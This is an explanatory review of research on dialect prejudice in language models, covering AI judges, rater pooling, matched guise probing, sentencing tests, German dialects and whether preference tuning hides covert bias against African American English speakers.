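In AI feedback, a language model judges answers in place of human raters. Its instructions include written criteria for a good answer. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of the method, takes these criteria from a list of principles. AI feedback is much cheaper than paying people, and according to Chalkidis, most of the post-training data for recent Llama and Qwen models is model-generated.

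Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues tested were trained on GPT-4's judgments. Two of them, Tülu 2 DPO and Zephyr, used the same dataset of these judgments, UltraFeedback. Human raters influenced the three models only indirectly, through GPT-4's training, and OpenAI has published nothing about who those raters were. The people who wrote the criteria GPT-4 used for grading also influenced the models.

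Replacing many human raters with one AI model also means that any bias it has against AAE enters every comparison in the dataset and every model trained on that dataset. When one of 40 human raters dislikes AAE, the others' ratings dilute the effect.

AI judges treat the two dialects differently. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave three models the 2,019 pairs of AAE tweets and SAE rewrites collected by Groenwold and colleagues. The models rated each text from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. When rating one text at a time, they gave the SAE versions higher scores on good traits and lower scores on bad ones. Most of the differences were small to moderate, and those for articulation were among the largest, with effect sizes of 0.59 to 0.69.

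The differences generally grew when the models saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. This matters because preference data nearly always come from side-by-side comparisons. Some other versions of Llama did not show the increase consistently. Telling the models which tweet was in AAE increased the differences further in two of the three, so a note about dialect in an AI judge's instructions could backfire.

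These are ratings of tweets, not choices between answers, and the pairs differ slightly in meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports a related result. Six tuned models labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and gave different labels to the AAE and SAE versions of the same tweet in 15% to 53% of pairs. A Google model had translated the tweets, so mistranslation could explain some of the differences. To reduce this, the researchers kept only tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into SAE and back, and whose back-translation AAE speakers found natural. For Gemma 3, agreement between the labels for the two dialects rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%.

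AI judges are also less reliable in languages with little training text. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that they judge the same content inconsistently across languages, with the worst results in low-resource ones. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that judges compare answers more accurately in European languages than in African ones, especially on cultural subjects. When the two answers are in different languages, the judges tend to favor the more widely used language. Zhou and colleagues found that models scoring texts one at a time did the reverse, giving higher scores to languages with less text online. Whether a model compares answers or scores them one at a time may therefore matter for languages as well as for dialects.

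It is hard to say whose views an AI judge reproduces. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), which also studies labels rather than preferences, compares how models and people from different groups label content for moderation. With three of the four datasets used to profile the models, the models' labels were least like those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most like those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. With the fourth, the closest group varied from model to model.

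### A shift toward American opinions

Ryan and colleagues also tested whether tuning changes whose opinions a model expresses. They used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionsQA, a collection of international survey questions, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with how people in seven countries answered. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

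The base version of Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, while Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The gap in favor of American opinion also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanian opinion, and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to Chinese opinion. It did not change significantly relative to German or Australian opinion. The other chat models showed similar trends.

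American raters do not fully explain the shift, because the other three chat models learned from GPT-4. GPT-4 may have passed on its own raters' opinions, or the example answers used in instruction tuning may have caused some of the shift. Sharing American opinions is also different from preferring SAE, since Americans who speak AAE hold American opinions too.

### How pooling treats a minority

Most training methods treat all judgments as if one person had made them. A hypothetical example shows what this does to a small group. Suppose two answers to a request differ only in dialect. Most raters choose the SAE answer 70% of the time, while raters in a second group choose it only 20% of the time. If the second group makes up a share *s* of the raters, the pooled rate is

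0.7 · (1 − *s*) + 0.2 · *s* = 0.7 − 0.5*s*.

With *s* at 10%, raters choose the SAE answer 65% of the time. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula then scores the SAE answer higher by

ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62.

A model trained on the second group alone would score the AAE answer higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The pooled model scores it lower, although the minority's preference is stronger than the majority's.

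The next table shows what happens as the second group grows. The last two columns come from applying the formula for the optimum of preference tuning, where β is the penalty weight, to a model that initially gives each answer half the time.

| Second group's share of raters | Pooled rate for SAE | Reward gap in favor of SAE | AAE answers after tuning, β = 0.5 | AAE answers after tuning, β = 0.1 |
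|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 31% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 60% | 88% |

Raising the group's share of raters from 10% to 20% cuts the reward gap by a third, but AAE answers remain very rare with β at 0.1. The gap disappears only when the group reaches 40%, and above that share preference tuning starts to erase the majority's answers instead.

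The first row is roughly what a representative American sample would produce. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* counts over 30 million AAE speakers, about 9% of the US population. They would make up a far smaller share of a worldwide sample of chatbot users.

### Would representative raters remove the bias?

Representative raters could not remove all of the bias, because some of it clearly has other sources. The base models that Yang tested already predicted AAE less well than SAE, before any rater had judged an answer. InstructGPT's raters were mostly not American, so if they favored SAE, they were applying a standard they had learned rather than favoring their own dialect. People from a different background could apply the same standard, particularly if the developer selects them for agreement with its researchers. The toxicity studies make it plausible that raters add to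 the bias, but they don't measure how much.

To measure how much annotators' judgments contribute to reward models' bias, researchers could show the same pairs of answers to speakers of African American English (AAE) and to the kind of contractors developers usually hire, then train one reward model on each group's choices. If the two reward models were equally biased, the bias would have another cause, such as the language model both started from.

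AAE speakers would also need to share a preference that differs from other raters', and the direct evidence suggests that many don't want AAE replies. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), AAE speakers preferred and relied more on a model that answered in SAE, mainly because the other model's AAE seemed unnatural or disrespectful. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that used AAE did no better than SAE ones, even among AAE speakers, although the participants were judging other people's conversations. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans, who wanted to choose for themselves when a model uses AAE and tended to prefer standard English by default in formal settings.

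These findings change the pooling example. If AAE speakers chose the SAE answer 60% of the time, even a reward model trained only on their judgments would score it higher by about 0.41. Calling that bias would be misleading, because the score would reflect which of the available answers they prefer. They could also be rejecting the models' poor AAE, in which case their preference might change as models get better at writing it.

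AAE speakers' judgments would be most valuable where other raters misunderstand the request. Suppose raters chose between a right and a wrong answer to a request containing Rickford's test sentence "She BIN married". Suppose also that AAE speakers were correct as often as the Black respondents in that test (92%), and everyone else as often as the white respondents (32%). If AAE speakers were 10% of the raters, only 38% of all judgments would favor the right answer, and the reward model would learn to score the wrong answer higher. AAE speakers would have to make up 30% of the raters to produce a tie. Most AAE requests are easier to understand than this one, but the example shows that pooling judgments can override what a minority of raters know as well as what they prefer.

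Even well-chosen raters can't teach a reward model about a dialect if none of the text they judge is written in it. Mire and colleagues found very little African American English (AAE) in public preference data. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to requests from OpenAI's customers, and about 96% of those requests were in English. Anthropic and Meta asked raters to write their own requests, so raters who spoke AAE could have used it if they felt comfortable doing so at work.

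The candidate answers have to differ too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows this for values rather than dialect. It surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement within each country over which answers were best. But 21 language models gave answers in English that matched only 41% of people's preferences. A typical set of four answers from one model included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time. Raters who wanted such an answer usually had none to choose, and standard tuning methods learned these preferences poorly even from PRISM.

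Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised that figure from 15% to 60%. Developers could also ask for one answer in African American English, but if the model writes it badly, raters will reject it for the poor writing and the reward model may learn to penalize the dialect.

The argument for representative raters also depends on training preserving what a minority prefers, and both the pooling example and PRISM's simulation are evidence against this. Changing the rating scale would help only partly. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that choices between two answers hide fine differences of opinion, and recommends also collecting scores and other kinds of feedback. Scores record how strongly people feel, but averaging them over all raters would still favor the larger group. Training separate reward models for different groups would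 avoid the averaging but would have its own drawbacks.

How developers assign requests to raters may matter as much as whom they hire. Suppose again that AAE speakers are 10% of the raters and choose the SAE answer 20% of the time. If the developer assigns AAE requests at random, the reward model learns to favor SAE answers to them by 0.62. If the developer keeps the same raters but sends those requests only to AAE speakers, the reward model learns to favor AAE answers by 1.39. This works only if the reward model recognizes AAE requests and treats them differently, which the 17 models that Mire and colleagues tested barely did.

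## How prejudice against dialect speakers is measured

Language models tend to associate text in African American English (AAE) with worse personal traits than the same content in Standard American English (SAE), even when nobody mentions the writer's race. Researchers have found this in models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Haiku 4.5, and a similar prejudice against German dialects in GPT-5 Mini. It is much less clear how often these associations would change a real decision about someone, since in most of the tests models only describe the person who wrote a tweet.

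Prejudice is covert when dialect alone triggers it, and overt when it appears after the prompt names the group or the dialect. A model can describe Black people very favorably when asked about them directly and still associate a text in African American English (AAE) with laziness.

### From listeners to language models

Sociolinguists have used matched guise tests since about 1960 to study attitudes that people may not admit to. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers on traits such as intelligence or honesty. In the most controlled version, one person makes both recordings and the listeners believe they are hearing two people, so different voices can't explain a difference in ratings.

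*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri et al., 2024) cites several such experiments with AAE. Listeners identified AAE speakers as Black more often than chance, and attached racial stereotypes to them without knowing their race. When a Black speaker gave an alibi in AAE instead of SAE, listeners thought the speaker was more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy.

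To test language models in the same way, Hofmann and colleagues developed matched guise probing, which uses written text instead of recordings:

1. Take two texts with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" in AAE and "I am so happy when I wake up" in SAE.
2. Put each text into a prompt about its author, such as "A person who says … tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to a trait, such as "lazy", as the next word.
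4. Divide the probability after the AAE text by the probability after the SAE text, take the logarithm, and average the results over all pairs.

For a trait *x* and *n* pairs of texts, the score is

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) · Σ ln [ P(*x* after AAE text *i*) / P(*x* after SAE text *i*) ].

A positive score means that the model associates the trait more with AAE, and a negative score means that it associates the trait more with SAE. Here is a hypothetical example with two pairs of texts and the trait "lazy":

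| Pair | Probability after AAE | Probability after SAE | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 0.75 | −0.29 |

The average logarithm is 0.20. Since e^0.20 is about 1.22, "lazy" is typically 22% more likely after the AAE text.

The score is built from ratios, so it doesn't depend on how often the model calls people lazy in general. This makes it sensitive to dialect, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to use the word "lazy". A rise from 0.001% to 0.002% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 20%.

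Hofmann and colleagues also compared tweets that were not translations of each other. With no pairs to compare, they divided the trait's average probability after the AAE texts by its average probability after the SAE texts. In the example above, both averages are 2.5%, so this version of the score would be zero. The two versions can disagree because the first gives every pair equal weight, while the second depends mostly on the texts that make the trait most likely.

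### Old stereotypes in early models

The 2024 study covered 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). The models date from 2019 to 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about particular models, but they still help trace where the prejudice comes from. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through preference tuning, so the other ten versions must have learned whatever they did about AAE speakers from earlier stages of training.

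The matched texts were the 2,019 tweet pairs that Groenwold and colleagues collected. The traits came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans were given a list of 84 adjectives and picked the five that best described an ethnic group. Other researchers repeated the exercise in 2012. Hofmann and colleagues used the 37 adjectives that every model could produce as a single token. They also ran an overt version of the test, which replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White".

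| Source | Five strongest traits |
|---|---|
| People describing African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People describing African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, given AAE text | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, given AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| GPT-4, given the word "Black" | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

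The covert associations most closely resembled the oldest human stereotypes. GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 list and 0.23 against the 2012 list, on a scale where 1 means a model ranks the humans' five adjectives first and in the same order. Random rankings averaged 0.16.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes about AAE speakers are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. But the people in the Princeton studies knew they were describing a racial group, and many may have held back, whereas the models were given only tweets in dialect. A fairer comparison would show people the same tweets without naming a race, and their answers might be just as negative.

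A list of five adjectives also doesn't show how strong an association is. To measure this, the researchers subtracted the average score of the other adjectives from the average score of those in the 1933 stereotype. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports in its supplement that the difference on the matched tweets averaged 0.097 for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. This means AAE made the stereotypical adjectives about 10% more likely relative to the others. A shift of that size can fill the top of a ranking with insults even if each probability changes only modestly.

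### Dialect or just unusual text?

To check whether models react badly to any text that departs from standard English, Hofmann and colleagues randomly changed letters and words in the SAE tweets. The altered tweets produced a stereotype strength of 0.048, half that of AAE, although they were far harder for the models to predict. The researchers suggest that random deletions sometimes imitate AAE, for example by removing "is" or the final "g" of "going". A general association between careless-looking text and traits like laziness could also explain some of the stereotyping of AAE, but at most half.

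Tests of single features support the link between the stereotypes and AAE. Habitual "be" had the strongest effect, with a stereotype strength of 0.111 when "she be drinking" replaced "she's usually drinking". Dropping the "-s" from "she sings" gave only 0.013. An invented error that is not part of AAE, "he am going", had no significant effect.

In a further comparison of the same stories in three dialects, stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English. The Indian English score was not significantly different from zero. But the test measured only stereotypes about African Americans, so it would miss any different prejudices a model might have against Indian English speakers.

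### Jobs and court cases

In a second set of tests, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models associated AAE most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. Occupations they associated more with AAE tended to have lower prestige in a US survey, and the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

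It is unclear whether this pattern holds for preference-tuned models. The link with prestige was significant for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 but not for GPT-3.5, which strongly associated AAE with music and entertainment. The researchers could not run the test on GPT-4 because OpenAI disclosed only the probabilities of the five most likely next words.

For the court cases, each prompt described a defendant, quoted a tweet unrelated to any crime as the defendant's statement, and left the verdict or sentence for the model to complete. In one version, the defendant was accused of an unspecified crime and the options were "acquitted" and "convicted". In the other, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the options were "life" and "death".

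| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Sentenced to death, AAE | Sentenced to death, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

Every difference was significant except T5's. Two of the smaller versions, RoBERTa base and T5 base, chose death more often for SAE. The conviction gap was widest in the two preference-tuned models, but these also differed from the others in size and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Hofmann and colleagues examine that effect separately by comparing GPT-3.5 with its predecessor.

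The percentages for all models combine matched tweets with unrelated ones, which differ in topic as well as dialect. For the matched tweets, the conviction rates were 67.6% for AAE and 59.1% for SAE, and the death-sentence rates were 27.3% and 24.3%. Dialect alone therefore accounts for a larger gap in convictions than the combined percentages show, and a smaller gap in death sentences.

These rates measure how often a tweet shifted a model toward conviction or death, not how often the model would have chosen those outcomes. To correct for each model's general preference, the researchers compared its probabilities after a tweet with those for the same prompt without one. Suppose a model gives "life" 90% and "death" 10% without a tweet, and 88% and 12% with one. This counts as a death sentence because the probability of "death" has risen by a fifth while that of "life" has fallen, even though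 the model still strongly favors life. The method is a fair way to show that AAE pushes the models toward harsher outcomes, but it provides little evidence about what verdicts they would give.

### Ratings of one text and of two

Kondapally and colleagues applied the idea to three later models, all post-trained: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. They had the models rate the same tweet pairs on 12 traits instead of measuring the probabilities of adjectives. The traits formed six pairs of opposites, such as politeness and rudeness. Each model rated every tweet five times, and the researchers used the most common rating.

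Side-by-side comparison mostly strengthened the models' preference for the Standard American English versions, except on the trait of determination. It raised DeepSeek-V3's average effect size by about 52% and the number of traits with an effect above 0.5 from 8 to 11.

The effect size can grow without the ratings moving further apart, because Kondapally and colleagues divide the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. If the average difference stays at 0.3 points while the standard deviation falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the effect size rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Seeing both texts could lower the standard deviation by making a model's ratings more consistent. But the average absolute gap between the two ratings also grew, which greater consistency alone would not produce.

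Side-by-side comparison might also reveal a preference that a coarse rating scale hides. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a study of how models respond to spoken accents, found that ratings of the models' replies clustered at 3 out of 5, which made differences between accents hard to see. Direct comparisons showed them more clearly, with replies to speakers with an Eastern European accent winning only 31.6% of the time. For a job applicant, it makes little difference whether comparison creates the bias or exposes it, because employers choose between candidates.

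A bigger problem is that the ratings describe tweets rather than the people who wrote them. Kondapally and colleagues asked the models to rate each tweet's content, partly to avoid reinforcing stereotypes about people. The largest effects in the one-at-a-time test were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which can all describe a piece of writing. A low articulation rating for an AAE tweet might therefore reflect the norms of formal SAE rather than a judgment of its author. Differences in ratings for stupidity or laziness are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence of prejudice against people.

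### Speakers of German dialects

Models also show this kind of prejudice against speakers of German dialects. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini on seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. They took 50 Wikipedia articles in each variety, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and had a native speaker correct the translations.

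From research on how Germans perceive dialects, they selected six traits that people attribute to dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated. They then gave each model two writers, one using dialect and one using standard German, and two tasks:

- **Association:** the model assigned each of ten adjectives, such as "scholarly" or "illiterate", to one of the writers.
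- **Decision:** the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then decided, for example, which of them should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker.

Both tasks produce a score from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means every choice went against it.

GPT-5 Mini consistently linked the dialect texts with a lack of education, scoring 1.0 on the association task for "uneducated". It scored 0.91 on the corresponding decisions, meaning that about 95% of its choices followed the stereotype. Across all models, traits and ways of presenting the dialect, 113 of 120 association scores and 117 of 120 decision scores showed significant bias. In the association task, models often reversed the one favorable stereotype, that dialect speakers are friendly, and described the writers as unfriendly.

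Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. When the prompts included the writers' texts, the larger model was more biased in 18 of the 20 significant differences in the association task and all 22 in the decision task. German dialect also generally produced more bias than standard German with random errors, which matches the earlier result for African American English.

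These scores show how consistently a model prefers one answer, not how strongly. Each adjective had to go to one of the two writers, so a model with a very slight preference could score 1.0 if it followed that preference every time. "Rural" is also a doubtful measure of prejudice, because German dialects are more common outside cities. The choice between psychiatrist and farmworker is more troubling, because a Wikipedia article's dialect doesn't show that its author is unqualified. In the profiles the models wrote themselves, they often described the dialect writers as linguists, which makes the results harder still to interpret.

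### A small replication on newer models

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, repeated parts of Hofmann and colleagues' work with 15 pairs of sentences. They tested three small models released before 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini. In one test, each model chose three adjectives from a list of six, half of them insulting. The table shows how many AAE and SAE texts, out of 15 each, received each answer.

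| Answer | Claude Haiku 4.5, AAE / SAE | Llama 3.2, AAE / SAE | Phi-4 Mini, AAE / SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lazy" | 10 / 3 | 14 / 10 | 8 / 3 |
| "Intelligent" | 7 / 14 | 6 / 14 | 14 / 15 |
| Janitor, not software engineer | 14 / 8 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Trusted with an important task | 3 / 4 | 7 / 11 | 4 / 8 |

All three models called the AAE writers lazy more often, but the other results varied. Claude Haiku showed a clear difference in jobs and almost none in trust, while Phi-4 Mini showed the opposite. When asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble, the models nearly always answered no for both dialects.

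With only 15 pairs, one or two unusual sentences can noticeably change a result. Some pairs also differ in more than dialect. "I am exhausted after working all day" became "I be tired as hell after workin all day", which is more informal and contains a mild swear word. The replication shows that covert prejudice persisted after the models of 2023, but not whether it has become weaker or stronger. It also didn't test the largest models of 2026.

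### Naming a race and naming a dialect

Three studies seem to contradict each other about overt prejudice, but they use "overt" to mean different things. Hofmann and colleagues found that models were much more positive when the prompt was overt. Kondapally and colleagues report the opposite, as do Bui and colleagues, and both groups present their result as contrary to earlier work.

| Study | What the prompt names | Result compared with dialect text alone |
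|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Race | More favorable traits |
| Kondapally and colleagues, one text at a time | Dialect | Similar overall, with less bias in two of three models |
| Kondapally and colleagues, side by side | Dialect | More bias in two of three models |
| Bui and colleagues | Dialect | More bias in most significant comparisons |

A model could easily show all these patterns at once. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting racial groups, so the word "Black" may prompt a careful or flattering answer. They have probably focused less on dialect names, so a label such as "African American Vernacular English" might make the model respond to the dialect without the same caution.

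The studies' prompts also differ in form. Kondapally and colleagues added the label to a tweet that the model could still read. In the other two studies, the label replaced the text, so the model had nothing else to judge. Kondapally and colleagues also found the increase only in side-by-side comparisons, which Hofmann and colleagues did not use.

A model can infer race from dialect, so the two are not fully separate. When Ullasci and colleagues asked for names that might fit each writer, Claude Haiku suggested Deshawn, Jamal and Tyrone for the AAE texts and never for the SAE texts. It had evidently connected the dialect with Black men, but it didn't assign the writers the favorable traits that older models had assigned when the prompt named the race.

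A direct test would give the same models the same texts labeled with the author's race, labeled with the dialect, and unlabeled. None of these studies did that, so the idea that the type of label explains their different results is still a guess.

### From tweets to real decisions

Much of the evidence about AAE comes from one set of 2,019 tweet pairs, so a flaw in those pairs affects several studies. In one example that Hofmann and colleagues reproduce, the SAE version mistranslates "finna go to sleep" ("about to go to sleep") as "finally going to sleep". It also splits the unpunctuated tweet into two sentences, which could earn it a better rating for articulation regardless of dialect.

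The tweets probably also contain more dialect than most AAE speakers would use with a chatbot, because Groenwold and colleagues selected only those that a statistical model had rated as almost certainly AAE. When Hofmann and colleagues inserted AAE features into ordinary sentences, stereotype strength was higher with at least three features (0.069) than with only one (0.029). Someone whose messages to a chatbot contain few AAE features would probably trigger a weaker association than these tests suggest.

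Someone who asks a chatbot how to dispute a bill wants advice, and the model doesn't have to complete the sentence "this person tends to be" to give it. An association between the person's dialect and laziness might still affect the advice, but a test of adjectives can't show whether it does. When a company uses a model to judge people, the model would normally receive qualifications or other evidence as well as dialect, and an employee might review its recommendation. Strong evidence could outweigh a slight association, but the association could still decide a close case.

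*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tests something closer to a real decision, using complaints that consumers sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Two OpenAI models rewrote each complaint in 36 versions, as if by people of different ages, education levels and social classes who lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. The instructions required the models to keep every fact, so that the versions would differ only in how they were written. The models then decided what should happen in each case.

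The researchers explored the results for 2,000 complaints, settled on an analysis, and then ran it once on 1,000 new ones. This prevented them from picking whichever analysis gave the most striking result. The rewriting is the weak point because a model asked to write like a poor person from the countryside may produce a caricature. The 36 versions also don't include AAE as a category. Measuring how AAE affects such decisions would require complaints written by AAE speakers, with SAE versions that other AAE speakers had checked for meaning.

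## Whether preference tuning removes prejudice or hides it

Preference tuning has not removed language models' prejudice against speakers of African American English (AAE), and Hofmann and colleagues argue that it hides the prejudice. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tuned with human feedback, described Black people much more favorably than its predecessor GPT-3 did, but still associated AAE with insulting traits. How much of that contrast comes from preference tuning is unclear. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues tuned small models themselves. Covert prejudice persisted or grew, and overt prejudice did not consistently fall.

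### The argument that feedback hides prejudice

The argument rests on three premises: human feedback reduces overt prejudice, covert prejudice stays the same, and the feedback causes this difference. If all three are true, a developer who tests only how a model describes Black people could wrongly conclude that the model is no longer prejudiced.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to what people notice. Overt racism is easy to recognize, so developers filter it out of training text and raters mark it down, but few people look for prejudice triggered by dialect alone.

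Preference tuning may hide prejudice without removing it, because it directly changes the odds between two answers only if their rewards differ. Raters can penalize an answer that insults Black people, but chatbots seldom describe the person who wrote a request, so raters have few chances to penalize a model for associating African American English (AAE) with laziness.

### Model size and human feedback

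Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 on stereotype strength, which is based on the 1933 adjectives, and on favorability. Favorability is the average rating of the five most strongly associated adjectives, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
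| Favorability, race named | −0.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Stereotype strength, AAE text | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |
| Favorability, AAE text | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |

When the prompt named the race, GPT-3's top adjectives were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy", and GPT-3.5's were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". When the prompt used AAE text instead, GPT-3's were "dirty", "ignorant", "stupid", "loud" and "lazy", and GPT-3.5's were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious".

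This pair of models provides strong evidence for the first premise. The second is less certain because each average covers only nine prompts. A rough calculation from the reported spread puts the true change in covert stereotype strength between a fall of 0.02 and a rise of 0.09. Feedback clearly did not eliminate the covert stereotypes, but it could have weakened them slightly or strengthened them considerably.

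Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were overall more prejudiced against AAE speakers, even though larger models are usually better at predicting AAE text. The pattern varied between model families. The table gives stereotype strength for the smallest and largest version in each family.

| Model family | AAE text, smallest | AAE text, largest | Race named, smallest | Race named, largest |
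|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| RoBERTa | 0.118 | 0.166 | −0.058 | −0.090 |
| T5 | 0.005 | 0.113 | 0.088 | −0.091 |

Larger versions of RoBERTa and T5 showed stronger covert stereotypes but weaker overt ones. GPT-2 hardly changed with size on either measure. The largest size class contained only GPT-3.5, which had also been trained with human feedback, so its scores don't isolate the effect of size.

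GPT-3 helps separate the effects of size and human feedback because it is about as large as GPT-3.5 but was trained without that feedback. Its overt stereotypes were stronger than those of any smaller model in the comparison. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 was so positive about Black people, so something in its later training must have made the difference.

Increasing a model's size also doesn't reduce every kind of overt prejudice. When Bui and colleagues named a German dialect in the prompt, the larger model in a family was more biased in 14 of 19 significant comparisons on their association task and in 17 of 18 on their decision task.

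### Was feedback the cause?

The third premise is the weakest. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than human feedback, although Hofmann and colleagues treat the comparison as isolating its effect. OpenAI built GPT-3.5 on a newer base model trained on computer code as well as ordinary text, and used instruction tuning before preference tuning. Any of these steps could have changed how the model completes a sentence about Black people.

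Models can also show a gap between overt and covert prejudice without feedback training. RoBERTa and T5 had no such training, yet they described African Americans more favorably than participants in any of the Princeton studies did, and their associations with AAE were among the most insulting. Filtering of the pretraining text might explain the gap. Feedback training may still have widened it in GPT-3.5.

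Isolating feedback requires tuning copies of one model and comparing them with the original.

### Tuning the same model in different ways

Barnhart and colleagues did this with the base version of Llama 3 8B. They tuned copies with DPO, RLOO and ORPO on Anthropic's public preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. In these runs they skipped instruction tuning, which is unusual in practice but helps isolate the effect of preference tuning. They then measured associations with Hofmann and colleagues' probing method, using both matched tweet pairs and unrelated tweets.

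The base model associated both very unfavorable and very favorable traits with AAE, and neutral traits slightly more with Standard American English (SAE). Barnhart and colleagues found a U-shaped trend when they plotted each trait's score against its favorability. The table shows the average scores, where a positive score means that the model associates the traits more with AAE.

| Model | Unfavorable traits | Neutral traits | Favorable traits |
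|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| After DPO | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.24 |
| After ORPO | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| After RLOO | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.03 |

In the base model, AAE typically made an unfavorable trait about 42% more likely and a favorable one about 26% more likely. This may be because the AAE tweets are emotional and informal, so strong words like "cruel" or "brilliant" fit the people who wrote them better than "methodical" or "reserved". Barnhart and colleagues did not test this explanation. Mistral's trend had a different shape, so the pattern isn't common to all models.

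All three methods kept the U shape, which is why Barnhart and colleagues describe the changes as marginal. But they also strengthened the link between AAE and unfavorable traits. After DPO, AAE made these traits about 74% more likely.

A model's scores can also rise or fall for every trait at once, for example if AAE makes the model more likely to continue with a word that isn't on the list. To remove this general shift, the next table subtracts the average for favorable traits from the average for unfavorable ones, and the average for high-prestige jobs from the average for low-prestige ones. Positive numbers mean that AAE text, or a word naming Black people, pushes the model toward unfavorable traits or low-prestige jobs.

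| Model | Traits, AAE text | Traits, race named | Jobs, AAE text | Jobs, race named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | −0.22 |
| After DPO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| After ORPO | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| After RLOO | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.54 |

DPO made covert prejudice much worse on both measures. AAE made low-prestige jobs about 11% more likely relative to high-prestige ones before tuning, and about 54% more likely after DPO. RLOO had little effect.

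Overt scores generally changed more than covert ones, but they did not reliably become more favorable. For traits, ORPO lowered overt prejudice and raised covert prejudice, as we would expect if tuning hides prejudice. RLOO had the same two effects, but both were slight. DPO made both kinds of prejudice worse. In all the models, including Llama 3 Instruct, the five traits most associated with Black people were unfavorable on average, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-3.5.

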